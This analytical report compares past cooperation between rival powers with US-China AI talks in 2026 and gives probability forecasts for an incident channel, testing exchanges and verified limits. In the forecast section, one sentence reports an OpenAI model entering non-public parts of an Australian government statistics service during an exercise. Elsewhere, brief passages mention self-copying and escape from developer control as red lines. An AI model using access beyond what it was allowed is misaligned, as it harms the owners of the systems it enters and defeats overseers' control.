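A cause of an agreement should exist before it and not depend on it. Visibility qualifies, because battleships were easy to count before the Washington naval conference. Trust between American and Russian weapons scientists is harder to classify. It grew through visits that the two governments allowed from 1992, so it was partly a result of better relations, but it then made more sensitive work possible. Warm words and joint ceremonies were mostly results of better relations. The 1972 summit and the joint flight,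 for example, both came from the leaders' earlier decision to ease tension.

### Gains without an agreement

Spillovers usually came more from openness than from restraint, and some did not require any government to hold back. IBM published much of its documentation because it had thousands of customers, and Soviet engineers used what it published. Japanese companies modelled new consortia on SEMATECH even though it had turned away a Japanese-owned applicant.

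The weapon locks are the exception, because Washington chose to tell an enemy something it could have kept secret. Trade also depended on restraint, since British voters kept the market open to German goods by rejecting tariffs in 1906, though they were thinking of their own prices and wages. Neither country had promised to keep trading, and in 1914 Britain cut off all trade with Germany, including dyes. Openness can therefore create a shared gain without giving either side a reason to protect it in a crisis.

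### How much the cases can bear

Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. The eighteen episodes cover fewer than 18 of these combinations because many share the same countries and decades. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition was not necessary or not sufficient, but the episodes can't show how much each condition contributed. Recoding or dropping a few episodes shows which conclusions are fragile.

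| Change | Shared gains | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the 1922 treaty from 1941, and blame it for the war | 10 of 18 | The best case of a limit on weapons becomes a failure |
| Drop the two post-Soviet episodes | 9 of 16 | No success remains among agreements that exposed many secrets |
| Count Apollo-Soyuz as a gain because later spacecraft used its docking design | 12 of 18 | Détente looks more productive |
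| Assume the Soviet Union would have built locks just as soon anyway | 10 of 18 | No case remains of helping a hostile power make its weapons safer |
| Drop the Anglo-German naval race | 11 of 17 | Visible compliance looks almost sufficient |
| Drop the space rivalry | 8 of 13 | Much less evidence that cooperation survives bad relations |

Two findings hold under every change in the table. Trade alone did not bring agreement on weapons, and hostile rivals could still agree on narrow subjects. If the space rivalry is excluded, the second finding depends on the wireless convention, which is thin support for such a broad claim. The first finding rests on only one pair of countries, because the Americans and Soviets traded too little to test it.

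### Other readings of history

War on the Rocks' *Navigating Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century* sets much stricter conditions. It argues that lasting cooperation among great powers has required a stable balance of power, shared rules, some common ideology, and a looming threat or the memory of a disaster. The Americans and Soviets had no common ideology when they launched the rescue satellites. But the essay is about broad arrangements such as Europe's after 1815, which were more ambitious than anything in the table.

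Counts of rivalries also conflict, partly because they measure different things. Mazarr and colleagues found that 28 of their 39 rivalries involved a war, while *Strategic Rivalries*, a US Army War College publication, found that 76 of 139 ended peacefully as competition eased. Both can be true because a rivalry can include a war and still end in peace decades later. The United States and China, for example, fought in Korea and then ended their first rivalry in 1972.

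*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares international agreements by their powers, governance and a case of non-compliance. The comparison is useful for designing an institution, but it covers only agreements that exist, so it can't explain why other talks failed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists reasons for past cooperation, including risks that cross borders and projects too expensive for one country, such as the ITER fusion reactor. The table fits the first reason well, but the space station is its only case that depended on sharing a large cost.

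*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that they disagree even about the same events. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Some blame its failure on secrecy, sovereignty and domestic politics, and others on Soviet suspicion that it would preserve the American lead. One of the works concludes that a proposal that locks in one country's advantage can't look fair to its rival. Even so, an unequal agreement can last as long as the weaker side expects to do worse without it. The 1922 naval treaty locked in an American and British advantage, and Japan accepted it for twelve years.

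## US-China rivalry in AI and a forecast of cooperation on safety

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed on any limits to what either country may build, or on a way to verify such limits. That autumn, Washington made it harder for China to get advanced chips, and Beijing drafted its own AI export controls.

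### From Bletchley to Beijing, 2023-2026

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to keep talking, but the declaration did not require them to change anything.

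Later that month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks between their governments. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and they issued no joint statement. But each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations that year. In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced any plan to do otherwise, so the promise required them to give up little. The same was true of the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but that ban was a treaty, while the 2024 promise was made in two press statements.

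Under President Donald Trump, the United States turned away from multilateral declarations. China signed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States did not. Two-way talks revived when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed there that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Beijing summit also produced the phrase "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine.

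Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai note that trade negotiators now coordinate the talks on AI, whereas the Geneva talks followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific exchange. Trade teams meet often, which keeps the channel open, but the analysts expected the change to pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

### Washington and Shenzhen

The first US-China AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place in September 2026 during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 24 September Xi met Trump at the White House. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and to keep AI under human control. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted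 the United States to keep its lead.

The White House published the results late the next day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. China's version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also includes the dialogue and the channel.

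In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not launch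 major military actions by itself.

The two governments' accounts differ on several points:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders chose | Artificial intelligence |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting after September | By November | In November |
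| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange of practices | Not on the published list |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Not in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi's main theme at both summits |
| Rules for all countries | Trump opposes strong regulation | The UN should be the main channel |

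The most important difference is that the Chinese account omits the military pledge. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the Xinhua report of the Shenzhen meeting, report that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but they do not mention military decisions. Beijing published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so the omission is unlikely to be a matter of style. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific promise, or China may have preferred not to publish one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

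It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked for a date and the rank of the officials, and a foreign ministry spokesperson told him to ask the responsible department (Beijing Daily, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 17 November there was still no date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen does not mention a round. The leaders' own conversation about AI may have taken its place. Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026.

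Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people close to the talks. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two sides use the round to define a "major risk", then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. Public documents don't answer any of these questions.

### Controls on chips and models

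On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own, and he thought China was probably many years behind. A few days after the summit, Caixin reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist.

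The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in the week before the summit. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it. Zeng (2026) reported the exchange in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's report that month, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and American export rules also exempt published research. Scientists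 in the two countries can therefore still share almost anything they are willing to publish, and the controls mostly affect work they would rather keep private.

Trump has also ruled out the kind of regulation that a global agreement would need. In Shenzhen he said "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence, and that he would not allow them. China publicly takes the opposite position. In September a spokesperson said Beijing wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, with US-China dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

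### What researchers think is safe to share

Ben Bucknall and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sorted safety research by the harm that sharing it could do. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a flaw in software that both sides use. They found that verification research and shared protocols offered the best prospects for cooperation.

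Verification research is the study of how one side could check claims about the other's AI, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It does little to make models more capable, and rivals have a special reason to do it together, because neither will trust a method that only the other has examined. Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps for reporting an incident or running a test. They only work if others can read them, so sharing them reveals no secrets.

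Tests of what a model can do are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network contains expert knowledge about doing those things, and the results show a rival where the model is strong or weak. Two laboratories could still compare their testing methods without exchanging questions or scores. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would be fairly safe if it were limited in this way, as the exchange of Apollo-Soyuz docking drawings was.

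For *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui and colleagues read more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in the original languages. They found overlap in several areas, including concerns about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Negotiators could use this overlap to choose subjects to discuss first without an argument. The overlap is weaker evidence of what either government would do, since officials in both countries can put "reliability" in a document without giving anything up.

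Western and Chinese scientists have already begun to cooperate on AI safety without their governments. They met near Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing in 2024, and at the second meeting agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. In 2025 more than 100 contributors, including some from Chinese and American institutions, drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. It compares the work to aviation, where rival manufacturers share safety information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, likewise suggests that the governments begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he also warns, according to EconoTimes, that distrust could get in the way.

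### The case against sharing

Critics of cooperation worry most that safety work makes AI more capable. Training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which taught them to follow instructions, began as research on keeping AI in line with human wishes, but it also made the products far more useful. A method that makes a model more reliable would also make it more reliable as a weapon. China's nuclear tests of the 1990s similarly made its warheads both safer and smaller. Some members of Congress would cut AI research ties with China altogether. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to stop American companies and universities from doing AI research with Chinese ones, but it did not become law.

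Bessent objects that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says hackers are already using in cyberattacks. On that view, an exchange that helps both sides equally may still be a loss for the United States, because it can narrow the gap. The argument is strongest against sharing capable models and the chips behind them, but weak against sharing an incident report, from which China would learn that an American model had misbehaved and little about how to build one.

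The other main objection is that nobody could check a promise. A government can show that a person approves every military strike, even if that person is just pressing a button on hundreds of recommendations an hour. An engineer can change the software after the inspectors leave. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sceptics can fairly ask why a pledge on military AI would turn out better.

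Limits on training are easier to check, at least in theory. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme with three parts. Software built into each advanced chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to an inspector that the run had produced those snapshots. And governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. An inspector could then look for runs that broke the rules by checking a sample of chips. But in a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed six approaches to verification and found that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat.

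Speed makes this worse by raising the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds. In the earlier worked example of Coe and Vaynman's condition, a limit could survive a 10 per cent chance of success. At 20 per cent, the temptation to cheat rises to 11, more than the deal's value of 10, and the limit fails even with perfect detection. A battleship took two or three years to build, while a training run can finish in months and its result can be copied in hours.

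### The six explanations applied to AI

Trade does not seem to help cooperation much. In the closest precedent, Britain and Germany before 1914, trade did not lead to a limit on naval forces. The biggest difference is that the United States and China trade in the technology they are competing over. Britain could buy German dyes without helping the German navy, but China may use American chips to train its AI models. Washington therefore treats the trade as a source of leverage. Because trade teams run the AI dialogue, a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could stop it.

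Other countries made agreement easier at the Berlin wireless conference of 1906, the closest case of many governments setting rules for a new communication technology. The United States led the push there for an open system that included everyone. In 2026 it prefers to deal with China alone or to sign agreements that exclude China. China has been gathering its own partners, and Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, in July. For now, third countries are more likely to form two groups than to bring the rivals together.

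The weapon locks of 1962 are the best precedent for cooperation against a danger that both sides fear. A model that escaped its developer's control could likewise harm people in both countries, and both leaders talk about keeping humans in charge. But Washington and Beijing have not agreed what counts as a serious AI incident, whereas in 1962 everyone knew what an unauthorised launch was. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

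How much each side must disclose depends on what the agreement covers. The Apollo-Soyuz docking ring is an encouraging precedent for exchanging test procedures. For a limit on capability, the closest case is the missile factory monitored under the 1987 INF Treaty, where a sensor identified banned missiles without revealing the others. The sensor worked because a missile has a size and shape that its owner can't easily change, whereas a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving a shopping app.

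American domestic politics could end cooperation, as it did in 1999, when the Cox report ended contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories after accusations of spying. In November 2026 Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after *The New York Times* reported an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that secrets were lost. The largest difference from 1999 is that the president is the main supporter of the talks, so Congress would have to defeat him to end them, but this protects the talks only while Trump remains interested.

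The warmer relations of 2026 most resemble détente. President Nixon's 1972 summit in Moscow produced agreements on space, science and computers within a few days, and Trump's three meetings with Xi have similarly produced a dialogue and a channel. But Nixon and the Soviet leaders also signed limits on nuclear missiles at that summit, so the technical agreements rested on some restraint in the main contest. In 2026 the main contest is speeding up, and the United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the meeting.

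### Three forecasts

Each forecast starts from a base rate, calculated with Laplace's rule where there are few past cases. Each important difference from the past cases then multiplies the odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a factor above or below one. The factors are judgements, so readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate the forecast.

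| Event | Deadline | Starting rate | Forecast | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government uses the incident channel for a real AI incident, and the use becomes public | 31 December 2027 | 17% | 13% | 5-30% |
| Government specialists from both countries exchange methods for testing AI models, and both governments confirm it | 31 December 2027 | 57% | 41% | 25-60% |
| An agreement that limits the training, capability or deployment of AI, with a stated way to check it, binds both countries | 31 December 2028 | 4% | 2% | 0.5-6% |

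#### The incident channel

The best comparison is with other direct lines between rivals. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and first used it in a crisis in June 1967. The centres they opened in 1988 to reduce the risk of nuclear war passed routine notices about missile launches. The American and Chinese presidents got a direct line in 1998, but Jiang Zemin refused for days to take Bill Clinton's call after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, and the ministers used it for an introductory talk. China's defence minister declined a call in 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

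None of the four was clearly used to give notice of an incident in its first fifteen months, the same length of time as from the September agreement to the end of 2027. Laplace's rule therefore gives a starting rate of one in six, or 17 per cent. If the late call between Clinton and Jiang in 1999 counts as a use, the rate doubles to 33 per cent.

AI incidents happen more often than crises between nuclear powers. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The channel could handle an event like this if the service were Chinese. The greater frequency of incidents multiplies the odds by 1.5. But nobody has named the people who will staff the channel or the threshold for using it, governments are reluctant to tell a rival about their own failures, and some uses would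 stay secret. Together, these reasons halve the odds. The two adjustments take the odds from 0.2 to 0.15, a chance of 13 per cent.

Test messages and company announcements should not count, even if officials in the other country read the announcements. The top of the range applies if the two governments write down reporting rules like those Yuyuan Tantian proposed. The Soviet and American centres of 1988 exchanged messages steadily because treaties required them to.

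#### A joint technical exchange

Five earlier cases are similar enough to base a forecast on. In each, two rival governments agreed to official technical or expert talks. A case counts as a success if specialists exchanged something of substance within about fifteen months. The three successes were the docking project of 1972, the computing group that first met that October, and the American and Chinese work on protecting nuclear material that began in 1994. The two that did not meet this test were the satellite exchanges of 1962, where Soviet data came late, and the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, which had no second round. Under Laplace's rule of succession, three successes in five cases give a probability of 57 per cent, or odds of 1.33.

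China's published list of topics does not include testing, which was the centre of the American plan, and this multiplies the odds by 0.6. The chip restrictions and the dialogue's place inside the trade talks make an interruption more likely, which multiplies the odds by a further 0.7. The odds then rise by a factor of 1.25 because a fourth summit is due within days, the subject needs little disclosure, and specialists may already have discussed testing in a November round that neither government has described. The resulting odds are 0.7, a probability of 41 per cent.

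The forecast requires both governments to confirm the exchange. Bessent has announced things that Chinese accounts leave out, and if American confirmation were enough, the forecast would be above 50 per cent. Meetings between university researchers would not count, however useful.

#### A verified limit

To estimate the chance of a limit, it makes more sense to count years than cases, because the question is how long rivals usually take to agree. Britain and Germany competed over battleships for 16 years before the First World War and never agreed on a limit. The United States, Britain and Japan took about 3 years after 1919 to reach the Washington treaty. The Americans and Soviets took 14 years, from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, a ban each side could check with its own instruments. The United States and China have both had nuclear weapons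 for 62 years and have never agreed on a verified limit with each other. That makes two limits in 95 years, which implies a chance of about 2.1 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over two years.

Trump's opposition to strong regulation halves the odds, since the deadline falls before his term ends in January 2029. The odds halve again because software is hard to check and nobody has yet tried the methods for checking it between hostile states. But AI is moving much faster than nuclear weapons did, and a serious accident could change minds in months. The count also leaves out an encouraging precedent. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries. Together, these two points double the odds. The forecast is 2 per cent.

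The bottom of the range reflects the 62 years in which the United States and China never agreed to limit the weapons they feared most. The top would require conditions like those of 1921, when Japan concluded that it would lose a naval building race and the Americans had tired of paying for one. Neither government seems to be tiring yet, and each still talks as if it expects to gain from the contest.
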